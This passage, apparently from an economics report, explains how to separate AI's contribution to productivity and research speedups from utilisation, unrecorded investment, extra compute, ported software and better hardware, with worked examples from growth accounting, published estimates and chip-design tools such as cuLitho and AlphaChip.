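A factory that adds a night shift produces more with the same machines. If a statistician counts the machines but not the hours they run, the extra output looks like better technology. Factories tend to add shifts in booms and cut them in recessions, so the residual rises and falls with the economy for reasons unrelated to technology.

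Basu, Fernald and Kimball (2004), in *Are Technology Improvements Contractionary?*, corrected US data with the equation

$$dy = \gamma\,(dx + du) + dz$$

Here $dy$ is output growth, $dx$ is the growth of recorded inputs, $du$ is the change in how intensively firms use them, $\gamma$ measures returns to scale, and $dz$ is the technology growth they wanted to find. Nobody records effort, so they used changes in hours per worker as a stand-in for $du$. They reasoned that a firm short of labour will ask its staff to work longer and harder and will also run its machines for longer, so hours per worker move with effort and machine use. *Sectoral Solow Residuals* (Burnside, Eichenbaum and Tavares Rebelo, 1995) used a more direct measure, each industry's electricity consumption.

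Corrected technology growth varied only about half as much as the ordinary residual. Basu and colleagues also found that when technology improved, firms at first used their workers and machines less intensively, so the residual understated the improvement. Their explanation is that prices adjust slowly, so sales don't rise at once and firms can make the same amount with less. A laboratory with a long queue of untried experiments would probably keep its chips busy instead.

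Chips in a research cluster are often idle or waiting for data. Suppose the laboratory in the worked example kept its experiment chips busy 40% of the time last year and 60% this year. The computing it used grew by a further factor of 1.5, which explains a factor of 1.5^0.45, or 1.20, in research pace. Accounting for this lowers the remainder from 1.32 to 1.10. Longer working hours before an important release inflate the remainder in a similar way.

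Companies can correct for higher chip utilisation using the logs of their computing jobs, while outsiders might have to estimate it from electricity consumption. But the analyst has to find out why utilisation rose before subtracting the whole effect. If it rose because AI agents were launching experiments overnight, the increase is part of AI's contribution.

### Investment that nobody records

A company that adopts a major new technology has to retrain its staff and redesign its procedures. Accountants usually record this work as a running cost, although its benefits last for years. Measured productivity is therefore too low while the company is investing and too high once the benefits arrive. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the productivity J-curve. After adjusting for the unrecorded investment that accompanied computer hardware and software, they estimated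 that US total factor productivity was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than official figures showed.

Suppose 100 engineers at a laboratory produce 100 units of software improvement in a year. The next year, 20 of them write the automated tests and documentation that AI agents need in order to work unsupervised. The other 80 produce 80 units. In the third year all 100 return to their usual work and, with the agents' help, produce 130 units:

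| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded output | 100 | 80 | 130 |
| Recorded growth | – | −20% | +63% |
| Output including the preparation | 100 | 100 | 130 |
| Corrected growth | – | 0% | +30% |

A forecaster who looked only at the second year would conclude that AI was slowing the laboratory down, and one who extrapolated from the third would greatly overestimate future gains. To correct this, the analyst adds the preparatory work to output in the year when the engineers do it, then counts the tests and documentation as an input in the years when the agents use them. Some of the 30% gain comes from that earlier work.

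These adjustments can be large. Greenwood and Jovanovic estimated in 2001 that US gross domestic product (GDP) would be 13% higher if statisticians counted research and the cost of adopting new technologies as investment, with adoption making up 10 of the 13 points. They also simulated an economy in which equipment suddenly improves by 5% a year instead of 3.5%, while firms need time to learn how to use it. Productivity took about thirty years to return to its old trend line. The thirty-year figure depends on the learning speeds they assumed, and AI tools may take much less time to learn. But measured productivity still dips whenever preparation takes time and nobody counts it as output.

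Rented computing creates a related gap. Bontadini and colleagues point out that when a business buys AI or computing through a cloud subscription, national accounts may record an operating expense rather than the use of capital. Similarly, an outside analyst who counts only the chips a laboratory owns would miss those it rents.

### When spending shares misstate an input's effect

Growth accounting uses an input's share of income or spending in place of its elasticity. Robert Hall showed in 1988 that this fails when firms charge more than it costs them to produce one more unit. If labour has an elasticity of 0.7 and prices are 20% above that cost, labour's share of revenue is 0.7/1.2, or 0.58. The analyst then gives too little weight to growth in labour, and some of what the extra workers produced is counted in the residual. Hulten sees no way to avoid this within Solow's method, which uses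 prices to measure what each input adds.

Using shares of total cost avoids the problem of profits, but it still assumes that companies can buy as much of each input as they want, and chips are often scarce. Suppose a laboratory spends $60 million on experiment compute and $40 million on staff, and would pay twice the market price for more chips if a supplier had them. The last chip is then worth twice its price, so compute should be valued at $120 million and given a weight of 75% instead of 60%. In the worked example, where compute tripled and staff grew by a factor of 1.3, this change reduces the remainder from 1.16 to 1.03. An overlooked chip shortage could therefore account for almost everything that looked like AI's contribution.

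AI's share of the research budget can also mismeasure its contribution. A developer that uses its own models pays only the cost of running them, while an outside customer also pays the developer's profit margin. If staff can't use the best model as much as they want, that model's share of the budget will understate what it adds.

The alternative is to estimate the elasticities directly with regressions. Basu and colleagues used regressions only to estimate returns to scale and the correction for utilisation, and kept cost shares as the weights on individual inputs. Hulten notes that regressions may have too many unknowns for the available data, and that cause can run in both directions, since firms whose output is growing buy more inputs. A laboratory could avoid the second problem by giving randomly chosen teams extra compute for a few months and comparing their results with those of other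 teams. If it can't run that experiment, it could ask managers how many researchers they would give up for 10% more chips.

### Compute that AI's success attracted

Most of the corrections so far tend to shrink the part of a speedup that looks like AI's contribution, but an important one tends to increase it. Growth accounting treats investment as if it would have happened anyway, even though companies invest partly because technology is improving.

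Hulten gives an example in which output per worker and capital per worker both grow by 6% a year, and capital receives a third of income. The usual calculation attributes 2 points of the growth in output to capital and the remaining 4, the residual, to technology. But capital is growing only because better technology keeps raising output, and firms keep investing the same fraction of it. Without technical progress, growth in output per worker would eventually stop, so technology accounts for all 6 points. More generally, when capital grows as fast as output, the full effect of technology is the residual divided by $1 - s_K$, where $s_K$ is capital's share of income. In the example, that is 4 divided by two thirds, or 6 points.

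For the United States from 1948 to 1966, this correction raised technology's share of output growth from 34% to 64%. A simpler version counts capital as an independent cause only to the extent that it grows faster than output. For Hong Kong, South Korea and Taiwan from 1966 to about 1990, the simpler version raised technology's share from about a third to nearly half, which matters for the debate over whether those economies grew mainly by accumulating capital.

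Suppose now that AI tools make research 10% faster with a given amount of experiment compute, and that management expands compute in proportion to the pace of research. With an exponent of 0.45 on compute, the new pace $v$ satisfies

$$v = 1.10 \times v^{0.45}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v = 1.10^{1/0.55} \approx 1.19$$

AI's direct effect is 10%, and its full effect, including the compute it attracted, is 19%. Bontadini and colleagues describe this kind of feedback loop in the industry that produces AI. AI helps make new AI systems, which lowers their cost and encourages further investment, and that investment lowers the cost again.

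How much compute growth to reassign depends on why the company bought the chips. It may have bought them because AI agents made its experiments more productive, because customers were paying for its AI products, or both. Customers might have paid for those products even if people had done all the research. A counterfactual without AI research tools removes only the first kind of purchase, but one without any useful AI removes both. Purchases driven by investor enthusiasm about future automation are harder to classify. Because the answers can differ so much, the analyst should report the direct effect and the full effect separately. Hulten makes the same distinction for national economies, where the residual can correctly measure how far technology advanced and still understate how much growth the advance caused.

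### The computer age in the statistics

Economists faced almost all of these problems at once when they tried to measure the effect of computers. In July 1987 Solow wrote in the *New York Times*: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." US businesses had been buying computers for years, yet growth in the official residual for private business fell from 2.1% a year between 1948 and 1973 to 0.2% a year between 1979 and 1990.

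In the early 1990s, Federal Reserve economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel offered part of the explanation. Computers made up only about 2% of the business capital stock, so even very profitable ones couldn't have raised national growth by much. Sytsma notes that electric motors reached factories in the 1880s and 1890s, while productivity growth picked up only in the 1920s, after manufacturers had redesigned their factories around them.

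In the second half of the 1990s, productivity growth finally rose. To find out whether computers were responsible, economists separated two effects. One was efficiency in making computers. Manufacturers got far more computing power from the same labour and capital every year, which raised the national residual in proportion to the industry's size. The other was the use of computers. An insurance company that bought more of them gave each employee more capital to work with, which counts as capital deepening. For the growth of output per hour,

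$$\text{contribution of computers} = s_C\,(g_C - g_H) + w_C\, g_{A,C}$$

where $s_C$ is the share of national income that computer capital earns, $g_C$ is the growth of that capital and $g_H$ is the growth of hours worked. In the second term, $w_C$ is the computer industry's sales divided by national output, and $g_{A,C}$ is the growth of the industry's own residual. If computer capital earns 5% of income and grows 15 percentage points faster than hours, its use adds 0.75 points to growth. If the industry's sales equal 2% of output and its residual grows by 15% a year, production adds another 0.3.

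*The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (Oliner and Sichel, 2000) examined why growth in output per hour rose by about one percentage point between the first and second halves of the decade, from roughly 1.5% to 2.6% a year. The growing use of computers, software and communications equipment accounted for nearly half a point. Greater efficiency in making computers and the semiconductors inside them accounted for about a quarter of a point. Together, they explained about two thirds of the acceleration.

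Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh reached similar conclusions in *Raising the Speed Limit* (2000), using a broader measure of output. Between 1990–95 and 1995–98, growth in output per hour rose by about one percentage point. Capital deepening contributed about 0.5 points and the residual about 0.6, while slower growth in labour quality subtracted about 0.1. Only about 0.2 points of the residual's rise came from making information technology. The other 0.4 came from the rest of the economy, and they couldn't tell from the accounting whether computers had caused it.

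The economist Robert Gordon argued that some of the late-1990s productivity revival was a temporary effect of the boom, an example of the utilisation problem. After removing his estimate of that effect, he found no acceleration outside the manufacture of durable goods, which includes computers. But using later data, Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh confirmed in *Explaining a Productive Decade* (2007) that information technology had been central to the revival of 1995–2000. They also found that it mattered less after 2000, although productivity kept growing quickly. Some of the later growth probably came from cost cutting by firms under pressure to restore profits. Counting intangible investment raised estimated productivity growth for the late 1990s above the official figures and lowered it for the years after 2000.

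All of these estimates relied on price indexes that adjusted for quality, so a faster computer counted as a greater quantity of computer. Hulten describes how a 1986 study of computer prices showed that official statistics had largely missed the computer revolution, and how US statisticians then changed the way they measured investment in computers. Without that change, much of the contribution from making and using computers would not have appeared in the estimates.

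In AI, producing better models corresponds to making computers, and using those models elsewhere corresponds to using computers. AI research is a difficult case because the same laboratory does both. When it uses its latest model to develop the next one, that model is both last year's output and an input to this year's research. An analyst should credit the developers with last year's improvement once, then count only what this year's researchers gained from using the model.

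The precedent also shows that faster growth can be temporary. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares a light bulb with a microscope. Electric light raised productivity while people were adopting it. Once everyone had it, productivity stayed higher but the extra growth stopped. The microscope made research itself more efficient, so its effect on growth lasted longer. The paper concludes that generative AI has features of the microscope. A residual from a year or two of data can't distinguish between these patterns.

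### Joint effects and the order of counting

Joint effects remain a problem even with perfect measurement, as in the earlier example of new chips and AI agents. Suppose new hardware alone would make a laboratory's research 4 times as fast, and AI alone would make it 1.5 times as fast. If the two effects were independent, having both would make the research 6 times as fast, but the laboratory has both and works 9 times as fast.

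AI's logarithmic share therefore depends on the order of counting:

| Order of counting | Factor for hardware | Factor for AI | AI's logarithmic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first, then hardware | 6.0 | 1.5 | 18% |
| Hardware first, then AI | 4.0 | 2.25 | 37% |
| Average of the two | 4.9 | 1.84 | 28% |

The last row uses the Shapley method, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its partners. The analyst adds the causes in every possible order and averages what each contributes to the logarithm of the total. With two causes, this splits the joint effect equally. Economists compare two countries' technology in a similar way. They ask how much each country could produce with the other's technology, and Hulten explains that the Malmquist index is the geometric mean of the two answers.

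Averaging over all the possible orders gives shares that add up to 100%, and nobody can change them by choosing a convenient order. A cause that never adds anything gets a share of zero. The method is useful when a report has to give a single figure for each cause.

But splitting the joint effect equally is a convention, not a finding about the laboratory. Without AI, research would run at 4 times the original pace instead of 9, so removing AI would reduce the pace by a factor of 2.25. Dividing 9 by the average factor of 1.84 gives 4.9, which is too high because removing AI removes the whole joint effect, not just the half credited to AI. The average is useful for dividing credit fairly, but forecasters usually need the pace without AI, which the factor of 2.25 gives.

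The result also depends on how the analyst groups the causes. Suppose the new hardware consists of chips and a network, and neither is useful without the other. Listing them separately gives three causes and six possible orders. AI gets the factor of 2.25 only when it comes last, which happens in just two of the six orders, so its average share falls from 28% to 25%. An analyst should therefore fix the list of causes before doing the calculation and publish the whole range, here 18% to 37%, next to the average.

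Missing data are a larger obstacle. Separating the effects of two causes, such as AI tools and extra compute, requires knowing the pace of research with neither, with each alone and with both. Laboratories normally observe only the first and last of these four situations, although they could estimate the other two by giving some teams AI tools without extra compute and other teams extra compute without the tools. The six causes listed at the start have 64 possible combinations.

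## Estimates of AI's share in productivity and research

Economists, like laboratories, cannot observe what would have happened without AI, but several have published figures that a forecaster might start from. One attributes half of recent US productivity growth to software, while another predicts that AI will add less than a tenth of a percentage point to yearly growth. Much of the gap comes from differences in what they counted as AI.

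### Software's half of US productivity growth

US output per hour grew 2.0% a year from 2017 to 2024. In *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025) attribute about 1.0 percentage point of that annual growth to the production and use of software. They use essentially the same method that economists applied to computers in the 1990s.

The residual grew by 5.6% a year in software-producing industries, which make up 6.3% of the business economy, so the production effect is about 0.35 percentage points (the published figure is 0.37). Software capital per hour worked grew by nearly 10% a year and accounted for 6.9% of income, which adds a use effect of 0.67 points. About a third of the use effect came from the software industries' own use of software, the part that most resembles AI systems helping to build AI systems.

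Software stands in for AI here because Bontadini and colleagues found no separate entry for AI in the national accounts, but it is a much wider category. The software industries in the calculation include cloud computing, custom programming and newspaper publishing, and software capital includes every program that a business buys or writes, plus software R&D. Software also contributed about half of yearly growth from 2012 to 2017 (0.4 of 0.8 points), when hardly any business used generative AI. Most of the later period also predates ChatGPT, which came out in late 2022. Bontadini and colleagues leave open whether advances in AI caused the acceleration after 2017.

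The residual grew 2.1 points a year faster in software than in the whole business economy before 2017, and 4.7 points faster afterwards. For their projections, Bontadini and colleagues attribute the extra 2.6 points to generative AI. Multiplying this by the 6.3% share gives a narrower estimate of the production effect, 0.16 points a year, or 8% of productivity growth, before counting any extra use of software. This estimate is generous, since it assumes that nothing else helped software producers after 2017.

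Software's measured contribution is also hard to interpret for AI companies, because statisticians value R&D largely by its cost, including the computing needed to train models. A company that spends more on training therefore adds to software capital and raises software's measured contribution, but that spending is one of the rival causes in an attribution of AI progress.

Much lower figures come from task accounting, in which economists estimate how many work tasks AI could affect and how much money it would save. Bontadini and colleagues illustrate the method with rounded assumptions from a 2024 study by Filippucci, Gal and Schief. If AI could affect 30% of tasks, firms find it profitable to automate 20% of those, and each one then costs 30% less, the total saving is 1.8%, or 0.18 points a year over ten years. The result is very sensitive to the assumptions. Daron Acemoglu forecasts less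 than 0.1 points a year for the next decade, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of his empirical choices and got 0.7.

Economists also disagree about whether AI is visible in national statistics yet. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas saw signs of gains from AI in March 2026 that had been missing before a large upward revision to the data. Syverson (2026) still considers it an open question whether AI will bring an acceleration in productivity like those that followed electricity and the computer.

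### Fast machines and slow people

Jones and Tonetti look back to 1950 and count automation of every kind, from combine harvesters to computers. In their model, production consists of many tasks, and firms give each task to machines or to people, whichever is cheaper. More of one task is a poor substitute for less of another, so the tasks that improve slowly hold back total output. The residual then grows at the rate

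$$g_A = (z + h) + s_K\,(m - h)$$

where $m$ is the yearly improvement of machines at the tasks they do, $h$ is the yearly improvement of people at theirs, $z$ is growth from other sources, and $s_K$ is capital's share of income.

For US private business, the residual grew by 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023 and capital's share averaged 35%. Jones and Tonetti estimate that $z + h$ was at most −0.1%. The gap $m - h$, which is how much faster machines improved than people, must then be at least 1.3/0.35, or about 3.7 percentage points a year (3.6 without rounding).

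Automation's share of the growth depends on the counterfactual. A firm hands a task to a machine once the machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so the switch saves nothing at first. Measured at that moment, automation contributed zero. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving. Jones and Tonetti also estimate that at least 87% of the residual's growth would have disappeared if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. Stopping new automation in 1987 would have removed at least 50% of the growth in software but only 20% in computers and electronics.

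The weakest input is the automation rate. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the tasks in each sector and judge which ones machines did in each decade. Its answers imply that businesses automated 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. If the true rate was half that, the minimum gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1, leaving little support for the 87% figure. The results also changed between drafts. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti put the gap at 5 points or more in every sector, but by March the smallest gap was about 3 points. The January draft also found that freezing automation in 1950 removed essentially all of the growth.

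### More computing for each researcher

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) bears more directly on AI research. The researchers studied 151 computer-vision models published between 2012 and 2021, and estimated how much a model's performance depended on computing and how much on its authors' skill, inferred from publication records. They compared models published around the same time, so that all the authors had roughly the same ideas to draw on.

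For image classification, the elasticities were about 0.11 for computing and 0.25 for skill. A laboratory that spent efficiently would put 0.11/(0.11 + 0.25), or 31%, of its budget into computing. Estimates for different tasks and specifications ranged from 29% to 44%. In most fields of US science and engineering, equipment and software account for less than 20% of research spending.

The step from budgets to economic growth relies on a model. If $\kappa$ is the elasticity of new ideas with respect to capital, $\eta$ the elasticity with respect to researchers, $\phi$ the effect of past ideas on new ones (as before) and $n$ the growth rate of the population, ideas eventually grow at the rate

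$$g_A = \frac{\kappa + \eta}{1 - \kappa - \phi}\; n$$

Capital raises growth by making researchers more productive, and that growth pays for more capital, which raises growth further. This feedback is why $\kappa$ also appears in the denominator. With the paper's values of 0.4 for $\eta$ and 0.5 for $\phi$, increasing capital's share of research spending from 10% to 35% raises growth from about $0.98n$ to $2.16n$.

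On this basis, Besiroglu and colleagues projected that deep learning would raise productivity growth to between 2.1% and 2.4% a year if it spread through all of US R&D. That is 1.7 to 2 times the average of 1.2% from 1948 to 2021. The projection describes a distant steady state and assumes that computing would be as useful in other fields as in computer vision. The same kinds of neural network work in many fields, and their performance improves with scale in similar ways, which supports this assumption. But computer vision had unusually plentiful labelled data, and extra computing may achieve less where data is scarce. The growth estimates also differed between the two vision tasks, at 1.6% to 1.8% for image classification alone and 3.1% to 3.9% for object detection.

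Later evidence supports one step in the argument. Arenas Diaz, Piva and Vivarelli (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a complement to other innovation activities*, found that firms that adopted AI also did more internal R&D and invested more in new technology built into equipment. This fits the projection, but firms with ambitious research plans may simply do all three. The study doesn't test whether the extra investment speeds up productivity growth.

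The projection also assumes that computing can replace researchers fairly easily, so that computing's share of an efficient budget stays constant however much a laboratory buys. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, assumes instead that research has bottlenecks. In his model, a 1% improvement in research machines (AI included) initially speeds up research by 1% multiplied by the machines' share of research spending. As the machines improve at a fixed set of tasks, a growing share of the budget goes to tasks that only people can do, and each further improvement speeds up research less. Besiroglu and colleagues tested their assumption and their data fitted it well, but the data came from a decade when AI did little of the researchers' own work.

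### Counting papers

Most recent estimates of AI's effect on science count publications. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reports that Hao and colleagues examined papers from 1980 to 2025 and found that natural scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics that scientists studied shrank by 4.63%. The threefold difference is a poor measure of AI's effect, because scientists who take up new methods may have had more funding, larger teams or more ambition to begin with.

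Following the same scientists over time should help, but it introduces a different error. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a 2025 analysis in which authors' output rose by 36.2%, 52.9% and 59.8%, depending on the group, after they apparently began using AI. The analysts dated each author's adoption from the first paper a detector flagged as AI-written. An author who starts writing more papers has more chances of being flagged, so output tends to rise around that date anyway. Renault and colleagues simulated data in which AI had no effect and found similar increases. AI may still help these authors, but this method can't measure by how much.

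Publishing more papers does not necessarily produce more knowledge. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) identifies at least five ways to measure research productivity and finds that they do not rise and fall together. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026), papers that used AI were 16.1 percentage points more likely than others to rank in the top tenth for unusual combinations of existing knowledge, but only 5.0 points more likely to introduce new terms.

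Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein had a better comparison group in their study of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. They compared proteins whose structures were unknown before AlphaFold2's release with proteins whose structures were already known. Basic research on the first group increased relative to the second. This is good evidence that AlphaFold2 changed what scientists worked on, though some of the increase may have been research that would otherwise have gone to other proteins.

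Babina, He and Jiang (2026) find in *Canaries in the Gold Mine* that firms that invest in AI become more productive, and trace the gains to lasting know-how that employees build by working with it. A forecaster who credited the whole gain to the AI models would overlook the employees' contribution.

### The withdrawn materials study

For a few months, a paper seemed to provide a much more direct estimate for industrial research. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted it in November 2024. It was about an AI tool at a US company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder, the paper reported that teams with the tool produced 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more product innovations than teams without it. *The Economist*, the *Wall Street Journal*, the European Central Bank and the research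 service of the US Congress cited the paper, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*.

On 16 May 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* that a confidential internal review had found that Toner-Rodgers's paper "should be withdrawn from public discourse". MIT said it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research. It asked the website hosting the paper to withdraw it and contacted the journal to which Toner-Rodgers had submitted it. Innovation Growth Lab's *Experimentation Webinar Series* had featured the paper that March, and the organisers removed the recording.

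Forecasts should therefore give the 44% figure no weight, not even as weak evidence for a large effect. Its failure also doesn't show that AI tools are useless in materials research. It is harder to find where the figure was repeated in reviews and projections written before May 2025. Outside readers couldn't inspect the company's records, and they also can't inspect the records behind most productivity figures that AI companies publish about themselves.

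### What the estimates would mean inside an AI laboratory

| Estimate | What grows | What gets the credit | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bontadini and colleagues | US output per hour | All software and software R&D | No alternative world; the contributions are shares of a total |
| Jones and Tonetti | The US business residual | Giving more tasks to machines of any kind | The same machines, with no new tasks after 1950 |
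| Besiroglu and colleagues | Long-run US productivity | More computing in research | Research with today's spending pattern |
| Hao and colleagues | Papers per scientist | Whatever distinguishes scientists who use AI | Scientists who don't |

The 50% for software cannot be used as AI's share of a laboratory's progress. Nearly everything an AI laboratory makes is software, so the same definition would give a figure close to 100%, whether people or AI models had written the code. Besiroglu and colleagues' doubling is also unsuitable, because it comes from buying more computing, which an attribution of AI progress has to separate from the work of AI researchers.

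The methods behind these estimates are more useful than the numbers. A laboratory could copy Jones and Tonetti's exercise by estimating how much slower its research would be if staff used current AI models only for the tasks they gave to AI at the start of 2025. This would measure the value of giving AI more tasks separately from the value of better models.

Benjamin Jones's rule about spending shares also applies to laboratories. If AI tools account for 10% of a laboratory's research spending and become twice as productive per dollar, research on the same mix of tasks speeds up by a factor of at most $2^{0.1}$, or about 7%. If they account for 30%, the limit is 23%. The limit depends heavily on AI's share of research spending, which outsiders still don't know.

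## Chip design: separating AI from ported software and added computing

AI's contribution should be easier to isolate in chip design than in AI research. Engineers can run an old program and a new one on the same circuit, and people argue less about a circuit's area or power use than about the value of a research idea. But companies rarely publish all the comparisons needed to isolate AI's contribution.

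### Where the time goes

A large digital chip goes through roughly these stages, with a lot of going back and forth between them:

- Architecture. Engineers decide what the chip has to do and which main units it needs.
- Register-transfer level (RTL) design. They write code, often in a language named SystemVerilog, that describes what data each circuit stores and what it computes between ticks of the chip's clock.
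- Verification. They check that the RTL does what the specification requires, mostly by simulating it.
- Synthesis. A program translates the RTL into standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits.
- Physical design. Software places the cells and memory blocks on the chip and routes the wires between them. Engineers repeat this until signals arrive on time.
- Tape-out and mask preparation. The team sends the finished layout to the manufacturer, which computes the patterns for the masks that print the circuit onto silicon.
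- Manufacture and bring-up. The factory makes the first chips and the team gets them working.

Verification usually takes the most time. Surveys of chip engineers by the Wilson Research Group for Siemens have put it at more than half of project time. Manufacturing the first chips takes months, whatever tools the designers used. If placement takes 5% of a two-year project, even an instant placement program would save only about five weeks.

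It might not save even that much, because teams work on several stages at once. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* describes NVCell, a program that lays out standard cells. An overnight run on a single graphics processor (GPU) replaced about ten months' work by eight engineers, or 80 engineer-months, and produced cells that were at least as good. But if the rest of the team needs ten months to write and verify the RTL anyway, the chip doesn't arrive any sooner.

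### Four sources of gain

**Ported algorithms.** A placement program has to keep wires short without crowding too many cells into one spot. Many programs do this by minimising

$$\sum_{e} W_e(x, y) + \lambda\, D(x, y)$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the positions of the cells, $W_e$ is the estimated length of connection $e$, $D$ is a penalty for crowding and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Yibo Lin and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin and NVIDIA, which makes most of the GPUs used for AI, noticed that this looks like training a neural network, with cell positions in place of the network's weights. In *DREAMPlace* (2019) they wrote a placement program in PyTorch, a software toolkit for deep learning, and ran it on a GPU. It was more than 30 times as fast as RePlAce, an established program for conventional processors (CPUs), and its layouts were just as good.

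DREAMPlace contains no learned model, needs no training data, and starts from scratch on every circuit. Its whole speedup comes from the GPU and well-written code, although a forecaster who saw the words "deep learning toolkit" could easily credit AI for it.

Physical design software has many settings, and engineers try different combinations to find the best layout. In 2020 Synopsys, a large supplier of chip design software, introduced DSO.ai, which uses reinforcement learning to choose the settings. It launches many runs in parallel to search more combinations, and uses the results to decide what to try next. Synopsys reported in February 2023 that some customers had become more than three times as productive and had cut power by up to 25%.

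Extra runs improve the best result even if the search learns nothing from earlier runs. Suppose a chip's power use is normally distributed across runs, with a standard deviation of 1%. On average, the best of 10 runs uses 1.5% less power than a typical run, the best of 100 uses 2.5% less, and the best of 1,000 uses 3.2% less. Choosing settings at random 1,000 times instead of 10 would therefore increase the average saving by 1.7 percentage points. A fair control for DSO.ai is a simple search with the same number of runs.

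NVIDIA's PrefixRL, a reinforcement learning system that designs arithmetic circuits, has a similar problem. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* reports that PrefixRL's 64-bit adder takes up 25% less area than the equivalent from standard tools. NVIDIA's researchers wrote in 2022 that training the system for circuits of this size took more than 32,000 GPU-hours, while a standard tool produces an adder in minutes. The extra computing may have been worthwhile, since NVIDIA can use the adder many times on every chip. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the 25% reduction a conventional search would have achieved with the same amount of computing.

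**A better manufacturing process.** The same design becomes smaller and faster when a factory prints it with finer features. TSMC, the largest contract chip manufacturer, advertised that its first 3-nanometre process was 10% to 15% faster than its 5-nanometre process at the same power. Many of the gains claimed for AI-designed circuits are about this size, so comparing an old chip with a new one cannot show what AI contributed unless both were made with the same process.

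**AI that proposes or changes designs.** Here a learned model decides where a memory block should go, or a language model rewrites the RTL. The other three sources are often present too, because the model runs on GPUs, its developers usually let it try many candidates, and the new design may go to a newer factory.

### The two-by-two test

The basic way to separate AI from hardware is to run both methods on both kinds of hardware:

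| | Old hardware | New hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | $a$ | $b$ |
| New method with AI | $c$ | $d$ |

Each letter is the amount of work finished per unit of budget. The ratio $b/a$ is the gain from the port and the new hardware. AI's factor is $c/a$ on the old hardware and $d/b$ on the new. If these two factors are equal, the effects multiply, and AI's logarithmic share of the total gain is the same whichever change is counted first. If they differ, the changes have a joint effect, and the analyst should report a range for AI's share.

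All four runs must have the same budget, measured in money or energy rather than number of machines. If a GPU server costs ten times as much as a CPU server and runs a program 45 times as fast, it is 4.5 times as fast per dollar. The budget should also include any computing used to train the AI model, divided by the number of designs the model will help with. The runs must also reach the same quality, since almost any method is faster if it may produce a worse layout.

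Cell $b$ is the easiest to get wrong because it requires a version of the old method that competent engineers have tuned for the new hardware. If a company compares an AI method on GPUs with an old program on CPUs, it has only $a$ and $d$ and can't separate the port's effect on the speedup from the AI's. If both methods search, they should also get the same search budget.

### NVIDIA's cuLitho

cuLitho is a rare case in which the company published three of the four cells. It is a library of GPU software for computational lithography, the calculation behind mask preparation. Light bends around the tiny shapes on a mask, so a mask that looked exactly like the circuit would print a distorted one. The software works backwards from the circuit to a mask that will print correctly. According to NVIDIA (2024), a typical set of masks can take 30 million or more hours of CPU time.

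In tests by NVIDIA, TSMC and Synopsys on shared workflows, the GPU version ran 45 times as fast as before for masks with curved shapes and nearly 60 times as fast for traditional masks, whose edges are all horizontal or vertical. NVIDIA then added generative AI, which doubled the speed of the process. The AI model produces a nearly perfect first guess at the mask, and conventional methods derive the final mask from it. The versions with and without AI are easier to compare because the same physical calculations determine the final mask in both.

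For curved masks, the test looks like this:

| | CPUs | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional method | 1 | 45 |
| With generative AI | not published | 90 |

AI's logarithmic share is

$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 90} = \frac{0.69}{4.50} \approx 15\%$$

and the share for traditional masks is between 14% and 15%. So the port and the hardware account for about 85% of a gain that NVIDIA could truthfully describe as a 90-fold speedup with generative AI.

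AI's share of the hours saved would again depend on whether AI or the port is counted first. It would be 1% if AI were counted after the port, and 51% if AI were counted first and also halved the time on CPUs.

AI's share also depends on the missing cell, which is the AI method's speedup on CPUs. Neural networks usually run much better on GPUs, so the method might make a CPU system only 1.2 times as fast. AI's share would then be 4% when counted first and 15% when counted last. NVIDIA has little commercial reason to publish a figure for CPUs, but Synopsys or TSMC could measure it.

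It is also unclear whether the factor of 45 for the port compares equal budgets. NVIDIA states that 350 of its H100 systems can replace 40,000 CPU systems, so each replaces about 114. If each H100 system contains eight GPUs, as is common, one GPU replaces about 14 CPU systems. Using 114 for the port lowers AI's share to 13%, and using 14 raises it to 21%. A later NVIDIA post repeats the further factor of 2 from AI but gives no more detail about the test. About 15% is therefore a reasonable central figure, but it relies on a vendor's own measurements and depends on whether hardware is counted in systems or GPUs.

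Mask preparation is one stage between design and manufacture, and a chipmaker that can compute masks faster may choose to compute more complicated ones. The speedup therefore does not mean that chips reach customers 90 times sooner.

### AlphaChip and the choice of opponent

The longest public argument about AI in chip design is mostly about which comparison was fair. In June 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google published *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* in *Nature*. Their system, which Google later named AlphaChip, places macros, the large components (mostly memory) that the standard cells fit around. A neural network places one macro at a time and then receives a reward based on estimated wire length, congestion and crowding. Google first trained it on other blocks from its AI chips, known as TPUs, so that the training would carry over to a new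 block.

The paper reported that AlphaChip produced layouts in under six hours that matched or beat those of human engineers, who needed months. That difference in time, which got most of the publicity, doesn't isolate AI's contribution, because conventional placement software also finishes in hours or less. The paper also compared AlphaChip with RePlAce, which DREAMPlace had already surpassed in speed, and found AlphaChip's layouts better. It published no comparison with the best commercial tools.

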